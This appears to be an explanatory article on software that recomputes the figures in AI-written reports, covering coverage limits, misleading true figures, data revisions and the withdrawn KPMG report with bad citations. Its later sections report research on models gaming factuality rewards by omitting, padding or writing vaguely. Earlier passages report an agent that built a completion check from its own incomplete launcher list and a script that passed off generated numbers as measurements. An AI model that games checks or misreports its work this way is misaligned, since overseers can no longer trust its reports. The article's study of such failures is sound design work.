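The two methods are not fully independent, because the checker picked the entries given to the model. If the right entry was not among them, the model could not search for it. Rerunning the checker takes almost no resources, and anyone can inspect the entry and score behind each verdict.

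### Why an unconfirmed number may still be right

The checker left 126 claims undecided, and the annotators traced 80 of them to the right result, so treating "not confirmed" as "false" would have been wrong for most of them. Among the final eight papers, the annotators traced 19 of 31 undecided claims (61%, or 57% after correcting for how the researchers chose the sample).

To find out why the checker misses sound claims, Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 cases from the development papers:

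- In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry and the number beat every decoy, but the context score fell just short. This often happened in sentences with several numbers, where the words about the other numbers diluted the score.
- In 6 cases, decoys matched equally well because the files contained many similar results with similar names.
- In 18 cases, a different entry scored best, often a line in a log or a field with a general name.

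None of these is related to whether the number is correct. A sentence such as "sales rose 8.6%, costs rose 6.2% and the margin reached 12.0%" would be harder to confirm than three separate sentences with the same figures.

Looser settings help a little. With them, the checker confirmed about half of the traceable claims in the final eight papers, up from about a third. But precision fell by around seven percentage points, and the checker accepted three to seven times as many decoys.

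The same problem makes it risky to rank agents by the share of their numbers that a checker confirms. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker on 99 of the submissions, which contained 14,577 claims. On average, it confirmed 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in the other seven agents' papers. It confirmed 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, although GPT-6 Astra had given those papers high marks for integrity and 99% of their values appeared somewhere in the result files.

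The researchers attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are. They argue that the checker reads every agent's files about equally well, because it confirmed 50% of the traceable claims in their labelled sample from GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% of those from the other agents. But they had chosen the sample so that the checker had confirmed about 40% of the claims from each paper, which makes the two rates more similar.

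The figures for GPT-6 Astra also suggest the opposite. The checker confirmed 76% of all numbers in its papers on average, which would be impossible if it had found only a third of the traceable ones, so GPT-6 Astra's results must have been much easier to link. GPT-6 Astra may simply give its results clearer names. The average is uncertain because the checker ran on only four of its papers, with 113 claims in total.

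Whichever explanation is right, developers can have the agent save each result to a file under a descriptive name and insert the value into the paper from that file. This makes the number harder to misattribute and easier to confirm.

### When the experiment itself is wrong

A confirmed number comes from the result the paper describes, but the checker does not test whether the experiment was sound. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues found a paper whose script generated a figure by adding random variation to an assumed success rate of 0.85, and the paper presented that figure as a measurement. Such faults, where the code did not carry out the experiment described, were more than five times as common in their audit as results that did not match the code's output.

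The experiment can also be real but badly designed. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) give the example of an agent that applies a correctly programmed measure to the wrong part of the data. If that part includes examples the model trained on, the score will be too high, and recomputing it from the same data would give the same score.

Missing runs cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent plans 24 runs, four crash, and it reports the average of the other 20. The average will match the files, but the four missing runs may be the ones where the method failed. Waks and Glocker propose committing to a list of planned runs before the work starts, so that a checker can account for all 24.

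They also tested whether model judges notice faults without seeing the approved plan, using eight faults they had planted. At least 16 of 18 judges flagged each of the six faults that appeared as contradictions in the files. Only one judge flagged a missing file of results that the plan had required. The judges had no way to know that the file should exist, so this is weak evidence about their ability, but a checker that sees only the finished work also lacks that information.

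Even a list of planned runs helps only if someone draws it up independently. In one submission that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then built a completion check from the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, so a paper that repeated this figure would have matched the log despite the omission.

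Finally, a report can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct number. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which agents auditing the work reproduced every headline result they tested. Yet of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed.

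## How much of a report can be checked, and which claims cannot?

A claim can go unchecked because the extractor misses it, the source data does not cover it, or the software runs the wrong calculation. Each step removes a share of the claims left by the one before, so the share of claims checked is the product of the shares that pass each step.

Suppose the extractor finds 95% of the claims in a company's monthly reports, the company holds data for 70% of those, and the software translates 85% of the claims that have data into the right calculation. The software then properly checks 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.85, or about 57%, of all the claims.

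| Stage | Claims left | Claims lost | What happens to the lost claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in the reports | 1,000 | | |
| Extracted | 950 | 50 | They never enter the log |
| Covered by data | 665 | 285 | They stay undecided |
| Translated correctly | 565 | 100 | Many get a verdict from the wrong calculation |

The checker's log would look better than this because it omits the 50 claims the checker missed. If all 100 wrong calculations returned a verdict, a developer using the log would count 665 verdicts on 950 claims, or 70%.

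A developer can also use this calculation to decide what to improve. Halving the losses in extraction would raise the final figure from 57% to 58%, halving those in translation would raise it to 62%, and halving the gap in the data would raise it to 69%. In this example, the company would gain more by saving more of its data than by buying a better model.

Software can leave a claim unchecked even when the data it needs exists. *VeriFin* reviewed the claims that its system had left undecided and found that several of the missing values were in the company's filing. The system had failed to connect them to the financial terms in the question.

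Published coverage figures are hard to compare with the 57%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report 23%, but they count only confirmed claims, while *VeriFin* counts both confirmations and rejections and reports decisions on 49% to 100% of questions, depending on the test. The two also exclude different material. Alfaqeeh and colleagues skip whole numbers and one-digit values, while *VeriFin* leaves out questions that call for qualitative interpretation and, in one of its three tests, includes only questions with matching machine-readable filings. Much of the material that a checker would normally be unable to check was therefore excluded before coverage was calculated. Neither figure is an estimate of the share of all claims in an ordinary report that software can check.

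### Claims that code cannot settle

Better software would recover some of the lost claims, but others cannot be checked by calculation because of what they assert. These examples could all come from a commentary on the company with sales of $447.9 million.

| Kind of claim | Example | Why a calculation does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No accessible data | "Fewer staff left this year" | The staff records exist, but the checker has only the accounts |
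| Undefined term | "Sales growth was strong" | Nobody has said how much growth counts as strong |
| Disputed definition or denominator | "The company has 12% of the market" | It has 12% of a $3.7 billion market of specialist shops, but 5% of a $9 billion market that includes supermarkets |
| Cause | "Higher prices drove the rise in sales" | The accounts record what happened, and nobody knows what sales would have been at the old prices |
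| Forecast | "Sales will reach $480 million in 2027" | The figure to compare it with does not exist yet |
| Comparison with something unmeasured | "Our customers are happier than our rivals' customers" | Nobody surveyed the rivals' customers |
| Summary judgement | "2026 was a successful year" | The answer depends on how much weight the reader gives to sales, profit, debt and other measures |
| Omission | The commentary leaves out a business that the company bought | There is no sentence to extract |

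Whether a claim can be checked depends partly on the data. For the claim about prices, suppose the company records units sold and average prices as well as totals: 10.0 million units at $41.26 in 2025 and 10.2 million at $43.91 in 2026. Code can then split the $35.3 million rise into two parts. At the old price, the extra 0.2 million units would have brought in $8.3 million. The higher price added $27.0 million across the 10.2 million units, which is 77% of the rise.

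That calculation supports the narrower claim that most of the rise came from price rather than volume. It does not establish that raising prices increased sales, because customers might have bought 11 million units at the old price, which would have brought in $453.9 million, more than the company took in. To test the causal claim, the company would need something like a trial in which some stores kept the old prices.

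A forecast can also be checked in part. Code can confirm that the company's budget contains $480 million for 2027, but not yet whether the forecast is right. It can store the forecast and compare it with the accounts a year later, though by then the reader has already acted on it.

A checker that starts from the report's text cannot detect what the report omits. In the earlier example of the acquired business, a commentary that gives the total growth of 8.6% but omits the 5.2% growth without the acquisition passes every test of its numbers. A developer can check each report against a list of required contents, such as growth with and without acquisitions, but this catches only the omissions that someone anticipated.

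### True figures that mislead

A claim can match the data exactly when recomputed and still mislead readers. In a 2007 Republican presidential debate, Rudy Giuliani said that adoptions in New York City went up 65 to 70 percent when he was mayor. The city's data support this if the total for 1996–2001 is compared with the total for 1990–1995. But Giuliani took office in 1994, and the growth in adoptions began to slow in 1998. Comparing the start and end of his tenure gives a rise of only 17 percent.

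*Toward Computational Fact-Checking* (Wu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2014) used this case to introduce query perturbation. The method treats a claim as a query with settings that someone chose, then changes the settings to see how the result changes. Giuliani's claim has three settings: the length of each period (six years), the year the later one ends (2001), and the distance between them (six years). With both the length and the distance set to four years, the query compares Giuliani's first term with his second, and the rise becomes a fall of 1%.

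A smaller example shows the steps. Suppose a model writes that visits to a city's libraries rose 20% between 2023 and 2025. There were 600,000 visits in 2025. The checker keeps that year and changes the starting year:

| Starting year | Visits that year | Change to 2025 | Strength compared with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 610,000 | −1.6% | −0.18 |
| 2022 | 590,000 | +1.7% | −0.15 |
| 2023 (as claimed) | 500,000 | +20.0% | 0 |
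| 2024 | 560,000 | +7.1% | −0.11 |

The 20% is correct, but it depends on starting from the lowest year. Every other start weakens the claim, and one reverses it.

The last column uses the definition that Wu and colleagues chose for Giuliani's claim. For each start, the checker divides the 2025 figure by the starting figure, divides the result by the same ratio for the claim, and subtracts 1. For 2021, this is (600 ÷ 610) ÷ (600 ÷ 500) − 1, or −0.18. A negative number means that the alternative weakens the claim. The checker then combines the results into a score for robustness:

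robustness = exp(−Σ weight × min(0, strength)²)

The weights add up to 1, and a score of 1 means that no alternative weakens the claim. With equal weights for the four starting years, the library claim scores 0.98, even though it disappears if the count starts a year earlier. The score is this high because the strengths are fractions, and squaring them makes them small. The score may still be useful for ranking claims of the same type, but an editor would learn more from the table.

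The alternatives are weighted because some make more sense than others. Wu and colleagues call this "sensibility" and base it on naturalness and relevance. A setting is more natural if it fits the subject, so periods of four or eight years score higher for a mayor with four-year terms. It is more relevant if it stays close to the original claim. In the library example, 2023 would deserve most of the weight if a new director had started that year, and very little if the main library had been closed for repairs. A program cannot tell from the counts which of these happened. Without weights, a critic could also search for an unflattering period as freely as the writer searched for a flattering one.

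Trying every setting soon takes a lot of computation. The researchers used a monthly series of US unemployment with 782 values, which allows about 80 million comparisons between two periods of equal length. Their faster methods try the most sensible settings first and stop early. They also store running totals, so the sum for any period takes one subtraction.

The same search can recover details that a speaker left out. Giuliani didn't give his dates, so the program looked for sensible periods with a rise of about 65 to 70 percent. It ranked the periods behind the claim second, after a comparison of 1991–1994 with 1998–2001. Both comparisons fit the number, so it wasn't enough to identify the periods he meant. Human fact-checkers can ask the speaker, though Wu and colleagues note that this takes effort and often causes delays. If a model wrote the report, software can immediately return the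 sentence to the model with a request for the dates.

*Query Perturbation Analysis* (Yang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) reviewed this work and applied it to people and groups as well as dates. An advertisement in the 2016 US elections attacked Evan Bayh, a Democrat running for the Senate, for voting with President Obama 96% of the time. That figure was right for 2010, Bayh's last year in the Senate, but the rate was 77% for 2009 and 85% for the two years together.

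Recomputing the figures for other senators puts Bayh's in context. In 2009, every other Democrat and three of the Republicans agreed with Obama more than Bayh did. Yang and colleagues say that a claim lacks "uniqueness" if someone could make a similar one about many others. An example is the claim that only 10 players in the history of the NBA, the American basketball league, had more points, rebounds and assists per game than Sam Lacey. A writer could make the same claim, or a stronger one, about more than a hundred players.

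Query perturbation has had little testing as a detector of misleading claims. The 2014 experiments applied it to only two claims, Giuliani's and one about a congressman's voting record, and otherwise measured speed. The researchers also set the weights by hand for each type of claim. For a report that a model writes every month, a simpler version may be enough. The software could print each growth rate next to the rates over a few fixed periods, such as one, three and five years, and leave the judgement to the reader.

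### When the source data change

Statistical offices publish early estimates from incomplete returns and revise them as more arrive. A sentence about the economy can therefore be true when a model writes it and false a month later.

Suppose a statistical office first publishes an index of a country's output as 100.0 for the first quarter and 100.3 for the second. A report published that day correctly gives growth of 0.3%. The office later revises the values to 100.4 and 100.5, so growth is now 0.1%. A checker that always downloads the latest table would mark the old report as wrong.

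The verdict becomes worse than outdated if the checker mixes the two releases:

| First quarter | Second quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 100.0 | First estimate, 100.3 | 0.3% |
| Revised, 100.4 | Revised, 100.5 | 0.1% |
| First estimate, 100.0 | Revised, 100.5 | 0.5% |
| Revised, 100.4 | First estimate, 100.3 | −0.1% |

No release showed growth of 0.5% or a fall of 0.1%. A company can easily make this mistake if it saves each quarter's figure to a file as it comes out and never updates the earlier ones. A report written from that file would contain the wrong rate, and a checker that used the same file would confirm it.

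To avoid this, the checker needs to store the release date with every value and take both sides of a comparison from the same release. It can then give two dated verdicts, one on whether the claim was correct when published and one on whether current figures contradict it. An editor judging the writer needs the first verdict, and a reader about to use the number needs the second.

Sometimes nobody knows yet which values will change. *Selecting Data to Clean for Fact Checking* (2019) builds on query perturbation to choose which values a fact-checker should verify first when a claim is about uncertain data. One approach picks the values that would most reduce the uncertainty about a measure of the claim's quality. One such measure is "bias", which is zero if the alternatives on average give the same result as the claim. In the library example, a fact-checker would probably start with the low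 count for 2023, because every comparison with the claim depends on it.

### A report with bad sources

Recomputation takes the source data as given, so it offers little protection against problems in the sources. *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report by the consulting firm KPMG, shows how much can go wrong with sources. Published in October 2025, it presented results from KPMG's annual study of customer experience, along with case studies of companies that use AI agents. KPMG withdrew it in June 2026.

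GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the 45 citations behind the case studies in a KPMG report. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false citations, found that five pointed accurately to a real source, 28 resembled a real source but had a reworded title or an invented detail, and 12 were too vague to identify. The *Financial Times* verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. The Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them.

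The case studies went wrong in ways that involve no arithmetic:

- KPMG credited the Austrian electricity company Verbund with using AI agents to manage energy. The closest source was a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, and it did not mention AI agents.
- The source for a Japanese railway's AI agents was a press release from 2019 that did not mention AI at all.
- For the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" in the source were human staff.

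A checker that recomputes figures would have left all three undecided, since there is nothing to calculate. If the figures from KPMG's own survey matched the survey data, most of the report's numbers would have passed, and a summary such as "98% of figures confirmed" would have hidden the problems with the case studies.

GPTZero found a few numerical discrepancies. KPMG's user and health worker counts for Doctolib, a French medical booking service, seemed to date from 2022. The report also cited "KPMG research" for its claim that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, while a KPMG survey published the same month gave 71%. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, treats this as a contradiction of the firm's own research. GPTZero more cautiously allows that there may be a plausible explanation. "KPMG research" does not identify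 a dataset, so a cautious checker would leave the 55% figure undecided.

GPTZero says around half of the claims are fake or misattributed, but its own table shows a slightly lower share. Of the 33 citations with an identifiable source, 12 supported the claim, 7 supported part of it and 14 did not support it. One of those 14 seems to be a misplaced footnote. An unsupported claim may still be true, because a company can use AI agents without mentioning them in one press release.

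It is also unclear how KPMG produced the errors. GPTZero suspects an AI research tool, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. KPMG told reporters it was reviewing how the report came to be published and expects staff to validate content and verify sources.

Checking the sources would have caught most of this. A person or model would open each cited page and look for the passage that supports the sentence. This requires reading rather than calculation, but it is quick when the page never mentions AI.

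Errors in a source can also spread. The Decoder quotes GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, on "secondary hallucinations", false claims that people and AI systems repeat because they trust a well-known firm. Trade publications had already repeated the 55% figure. If a model puts that figure in a new report and cites KPMG, a checker that compares the report with KPMG's text will confirm the number.

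### What to do with the remaining claims

Leaving a claim undecided and saying why is the simplest way to handle one that code can't settle. This takes no extra work and avoids accepting false claims, but readers must then check the claim themselves. It also works only if they take the label seriously, because undecided claims can contain a large share of the errors. In one *VeriFin* test, GPT-5.5 answered 403 numerical questions about company reports and got 31 wrong. These counts are calculated from the published rates.

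| | Model judge | *VeriFin* |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 31 | 0 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 13 |
| Wrong answers left undecided | 0 | 18 |
| Correct answers left undecided | 0 | 62 |

*VeriFin* accepted no wrong answers, but it left more than half of the wrong ones undecided. About 23% of its undecided answers were wrong, compared with 8% of all answers. A reader who treated the undecided answers as correct would have missed 18 errors.

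Sending these claims to a person is safer but slow. In the example at the start of this section, 285 claims had no data behind them, and checking them at four minutes each would take 19 hours. Much of that time would go on claims that turn out to be right, so it makes sense to start with the ones that someone will act on. A person can also do things that an automated checker can't, such as phoning Transport for London to ask whether it uses the system in question.

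A model judge is faster and suits questions that a passage of text can answer, such as whether a press release mentions AI agents. A developer can require it to quote the passage so that a person can confirm the answer in seconds. It is much less useful for causes and forecasts. A model can find the page where managers credit the new pricing, but that page doesn't establish that the pricing was the cause. The software should label the model's verdicts as opinion and exclude them from the count of recomputed claims, so that the coverage figure doesn't mix two kinds of evidence.

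The fourth option is to make the writer define the terms. If a company defines "strong growth" as at least 5% more than the year before, code can check the phrase every month. A rule can also require every market share to name the market and every growth rate to give its start and end dates. Definitions deal with vague terms and disputed denominators when they are easiest to correct, but they don't help when a dataset is missing or a cause is unknown.

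*VeriFin* includes a registry of 59 financial measures with their formulas and required inputs. The system uses a formula only if it comes from the question, the filing or the registry, and otherwise leaves the claim undecided. Building such a registry takes work, and it may not transfer well because 19 of the 59 entries are specific to one of the benchmarks in the study.

The company should also fix its definitions before it sees the results. If sales grow 4.1% and someone then sets the threshold for "strong" at 4%, the claim will pass, but the check is worthless. Even with good definitions, a model can use a word that nobody has defined, either out of habit or because training rewarded it for avoiding figures that a checker could contradict.

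## Can a model avoid the checks by writing vaguely?

A checker can recompute "sales rose 8.6%", but it has to leave "sales rose substantially" undecided. If a developer scores reports only by the errors found in checked claims, a model can improve its score by replacing doubtful figures with words.

Suppose a model is writing a commentary that could include ten figures. It is confident about seven, all of which are right, and uncertain about the other three, two of which are wrong. It could print all ten, or print the seven and describe the other three in words.

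| | Ten figures | Seven figures, three vague claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 10 | 7 |
| Errors among them | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy of checked claims | 80% | 100% |
| Confirmed claims as a share of all ten | 80% | 70% |

The vague version looks perfect on accuracy, though it gives the reader one fewer correct figure. "Rose substantially" may mislead a reader less than a wrong growth rate would, but the reader can't tell that the model had figures and left them out.

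A score can change how a model writes only if developers use it, for example to train the model or to choose between drafts. Some systems also send contradicted claims back to the model for rewriting. A model that has to fix "sales rose 6.8%" can pass the next check by correcting the number or removing it.

### Honesty, habit or evasion

A vague sentence can honestly express uncertainty. If the accounts for one region are missing, "sales appear to have risen" describes the evidence better than an exact rate. The model may also have learned to write vaguely because texts with fewer checkable figures scored better in training. It is evading the checks intentionally only if it expects a checker to contradict a figure and chooses vague words to prevent that.

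A vague sentence may read the same whether the model lacked data, wrote vaguely out of habit, or was avoiding the check, but a developer could test for the difference by changing the task. Vagueness caused by missing data should mostly disappear when the source data are complete. Habitual vagueness would persist even then, whether or not the prompt mentions a checker. If a model gave figures when told nobody would check them but became vague when told software would check them, it would look evasive, although the warning might also have made it more careful.

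There is good evidence that models can learn to leave out what they are unsure of. *Only Say What You Know* describes models that mark each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write the answer mainly from the reliable steps. To create the training examples, the researchers checked the steps against web searches and had GPT-5 remove or soften anything in the answers that came from unreliable steps.

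The trained Qwen3 models wrote answers 56% to 63% shorter than before. Their scores still rose on a measure that combines precision with the number of correct claims, from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B. Training the same model to refuse questions it might get wrong cut the score to 44.2. When the researchers switched some marks from unreliable to reliable, the answers grew longer, and the opposite change made them shorter, so the models were using the marks to decide what to say. However, correct claims beyond a set number don't raise the score, so a model could drop some true claims without lowering it.

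The training studies below also show models learning habits such as leaving out detail or claiming not to know, but none shows a model choosing vague words to escape a checker.

### What happens when training rewards accuracy

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer open questions more accurately. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. VeriScore extracted the claims from each answer and checked them against web searches. If *F* of an answer's *T* claims are correct, the reward is:

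*F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + λ × ln(1 + *F*) + μ × relevance

The first term is roughly the answer's precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The logarithm rewards detail, but each further correct claim adds less than the one before. Relevance is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The developer sets the weights λ and μ.

Take a text with eight claims, all correct, and suppose the model is considering a ninth. With λ at 0.1 and no relevance term, the rewards are:

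| Text | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight correct claims | 8 ÷ 9 + 0.1 × ln 9 | 1.109 |
| A ninth claim, correct | 9 ÷ 10 + 0.1 × ln 10 | 1.130 |
| A ninth claim, wrong | 8 ÷ 10 + 0.1 × ln 9 | 1.020 |

A correct ninth claim gains about 0.022 and a wrong one loses 0.089, so the model does better by leaving the claim out unless it is at least 80% likely to be right. This threshold rises as an accurate text gets longer, reaching 88% after 30 correct claims.

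Without the detail term, the bar would always equal the text's current score, *F* ÷ (*T* + 1), which is 89% for the ninth claim. A model could then raise its score by removing doubtful claims or by adding claims that are almost certain to be true, even if the reader learns little from them.

Chen and colleagues tested several versions of the reward on six sets of questions. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

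| Reward | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
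| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the table, training with precision as the only reward raised the number of correct claims from 23.5 to 30.0, although the paper's introduction warns that a model rewarded only for factuality learns to write much shorter and less detailed answers. The judge liked the answers less, however, because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for detail made this worse. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

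The loss of detail is clearer earlier in the training. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, kept the one with the highest precision, and trained the model to imitate those. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of correct claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. This training also taught the model a new reasoning format, which may explain part of the fall. Still, a company that generates ten drafts of a report and publishes the one with the fewest errors per checked claim selects in the same way.

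Chen and colleagues trained their main model with rewards for precision and relevance but not for detail. Its precision was 23.1 percentage points higher than the original model's, and it gave 23% more correct claims. These results depend on automated judges. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores, though in different implementations, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

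### Lowering the error rate without fixing errors

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a model that gives medical advice. The usual way to discourage false claims is to subtract their share of all claims from the reward. The researchers note that a model can reduce that share without correcting anything, either by shortening its answers or by padding them with safe facts. If two claims out of ten are wrong, the error rate is 20%, and adding ten true but trivial claims lowers it to 10%. A model writing a company report could pad it by repeating figures from the accounts.

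They compared three versions of the training. With no penalty, the model scored highest on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, at about 0.68, but its rate of false claims rose to 0.08. A fixed penalty reduced false claims but severely lowered the HealthBench score. The researchers plausibly attribute this drop to excessive caution, but they don't report answer length, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model was saying less.

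To prevent padding, their own version of the penalty groups claims with the same meaning, counts each group once, and gives more weight to claims that are close in meaning to a sentence in the answer. It also scales the penalty with the answer's score on the medical task, from almost zero below 0.75 to half strength at 0.85 and nearly full strength above 0.95. In that comparison, false claims fell to about 0.035 and the medical score stayed near 0.665.

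Evidence refuted 2.45% of the finished model's claims, compared with 4.68% for a version without this training. The finished model scored 65.1 on HealthBench instead of 66.2, so the training made it only slightly less useful.

The sliding penalty has a weakness too, because it can give the less useful of two equally accurate answers a higher reward. Suppose two answers have task scores of 0.80 and 0.90, and 20% of the weighted claims in each are wrong. By the published formula, the first gets a total reward of about 0.78 and the second about 0.72. This can happen only when more than about 8% of the weighted claims are wrong, so it should matter less as the model improves.

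### Penalising vague words

A more direct approach is to count hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does this for models that describe images, which is only indirect evidence about reports. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the model's caption with a reference caption and checks each difference against the image. Its instructions already treat a hedge as an error when the image is clear. Software then searches the caption for a fixed list of expressions, including "possibly", "might be", "about" and "approximately", and reduces the reward:

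new reward = reward × exp(−0.1 × hedges above the allowance)

A caption may contain one hedge for every 90 words, so a 250-word caption may contain two. With five, it would lose 26% of its reward.

This penalty removed about half of the hedging without making the captions noticeably less accurate. Hedges made up 1.75% of the words in the trained model's captions without the penalty and 0.89% with it, or about four words versus two in a 250-word caption. False claims per caption went from 1.60 to 1.52, and missing facts from 0.76 to 0.80. But the paper gives no hedging rate for the model before reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether the training had caused the hedging.

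The same experiments give better evidence of omission. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, the model learned to write shorter captions that made fewer false claims but left out more facts. On a separate test, its score for stating how many objects were in a picture fell from 44.1 to 37.0 when the judge had a reference caption and to 31.1 without one. Scoring the individual differences between captions instead raised this score to 49.8 in the best version.

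A list of forbidden words would cause problems in a numerical report, where "about" is often needed to show that a figure is approximate. In Proof-Carrying Numbers, for example, a loosely rounded figure needs "about" to pass the check, and a hedge penalty would push the model to delete that word.

### Paying for an answer that nobody checks

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when a reward teaches a model to prefer an answer that nobody can check. In one task, a model must say whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and software tests that input. If it answers "correct", it gets its reward without any test, even when the program is buggy.

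Let *b* be the payment for the unchecked answer, *r* the payment for a checked answer that passes, and *p* the chance that the model's attempt passes. An attempt earns *p* × *r* on average, so training should favour honest attempts if:

*p* × *r* ÷ *b* > 1

One of the models found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. If both answers received the same reward, the model would do better by bluffing. The reward for the checked answer would have to be at least 1.36 times as large to make up for the risk of failing.

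The researchers tested this rule in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model finished by giving the honest kind of answer on no more than 20% of the relevant problems. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 recovered, because training against a real checker improved the model's attempts. As a control, the researchers rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, all nine random-reward runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with a real checker, five stayed honest, two collapsed and two were undecided.

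The mathematics test is the closest parallel to a report writer turning to vague language. A right answer scored 1 point, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer lost points. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so by the rule it should keep answering as long as a wrong answer loses less than about 2.3 points. With a penalty of about 9 points, both runs collapsed into answering "I don't know", even on problems the model had been able to solve. With a penalty of about 3, slightly above the threshold, the model kept answering.

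Suppose a report earns 1 point for each confirmed figure, loses 4 for each contradicted one, and scores 0 for each undecided claim. Including a figure then raises the expected score only if the figure is more than 80% likely to be right. A developer who raises the penalty because errors are harmful should expect the model to write more sentences without figures.

Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activity of ten collapsed models from the logic task. Before the training, they had fitted a simple classifier that used this activity to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. After the training, the classifier still ranked a random pair correctly 92% to 99% of the time, although the models now gave nearly all the puzzles the same answer. The models still had the information, so ignorance doesn't explain their answers. This isn't evidence of intent, because a reward that favours one answer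 can produce this behaviour without any plan to deceive.

All the models in the study were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results near the threshold come from one or two runs.

The models in these five studies answered questions, gave medical advice, described images or solved puzzles. None of the studies measured the effect in a deployed checker that recomputes figures in business reports. The incentive is the same there, but these studies don't show how large the effect would be. A company could estimate it by counting the figures in its reports before and after it starts using a checker, keeping the data and model the same.

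### Making vagueness cost something

Rewarding detail is the simplest remedy, but it also encourages guessing. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the version with the strongest reward for detail made 15.2 more correct claims per answer than the main model, but also 6.2 more unsupported ones, so only about 71% of the extra claims were correct. That error rate may be acceptable in a chatbot's answer to a general question, but not in a set of accounts.

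A more direct solution is to decide in advance which figures a report must state. The company might require sales, sales growth, costs and the margin, each for a named period. Software can then treat "sales rose substantially" as a missing growth rate instead of an undecided claim. If the system sends errors back for rewriting, the software can also reject any correction that only deletes the number. Someone other than the model has to write the list of required figures, as with a list of planned experiments.

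Publishing coverage beside accuracy takes almost no extra work. In the example at the start of this section, readers would see from "100% accurate, 70% checked" that something was missing. But coverage reveals vague claims only if they stay in the text. If the model deletes the three vague sentences, the checker can judge all seven remaining claims, and coverage rises to 100%. The model could also raise coverage from 70% to 85% by adding ten repeated figures. The share of required figures that the report states correctly is harder to manipulate, because the model can't change how many figures are required.

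The main objection to all these remedies is that they can lead a model to write with false precision. Suppose 210 of 400 customers in a survey say they would buy again. A checker would confirm "52.5% of customers would buy again", though with a random sample of that size the margin of error is about 4.9 percentage points. "About half" describes the evidence better, but it would count as a hedge and might fail a rule that requires an exact figure. The company can avoid this problem by also requiring the margin of error, since code can recompute both numbers.

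Bottman and Oblomkov found a related effect when they rewarded the checked answer too heavily. With the ratio at 2, their two code models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after training, about as many as before. With the ratio at 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, because they had begun to report bugs that did not exist. A model writing a report under similar pressure might give a figure for which there are no data.

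A model therefore needs to be able to say that a figure is unavailable without losing points, but only when that is true. Recomputation has an advantage here over checks that rely on web searches. If the model writes "costs for March are not available", software can look for them in the source data, accept the statement if the entry is missing, and reject it if the entry exists. This works for stored values and for calculations with known inputs, but not for figures that the model would have to estimate.

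## What has recomputation achieved in finance?

Company accounts suit recomputation better than most documents, because the companies have already recorded what many of the figures refer to. Those that file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tag the figures in their financial statements in a machine-readable format called XBRL, short for eXtensible Business Reporting Language. For one figure in Apple's accounts, the tag gives roughly this information:

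| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Company | Apple |
| Concept | Research and development expense |
| Period | Fiscal 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Value | 34,550 million |

Companies also state in their filings how the figures add up. Each subtotal is linked to its parts, with a weight of +1 for a part the company adds and −1 for a part it subtracts. For gross profit, sales have a weight of +1 and the cost of goods sold has a weight of −1, so Apple's gross profit is 416,161 − 220,960 = 195,201 million dollars.

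The tags and declared sums let a checker look up both the inputs and the formula. The checker still has to interpret each claim in the AI-written report correctly, because the tags describe only the filing.

### How VeriFin checks an answer

*VeriFin* checks the numerical answers that language models give to questions about filings. One of its test questions asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025, with the total removed from the table. The check has five steps:

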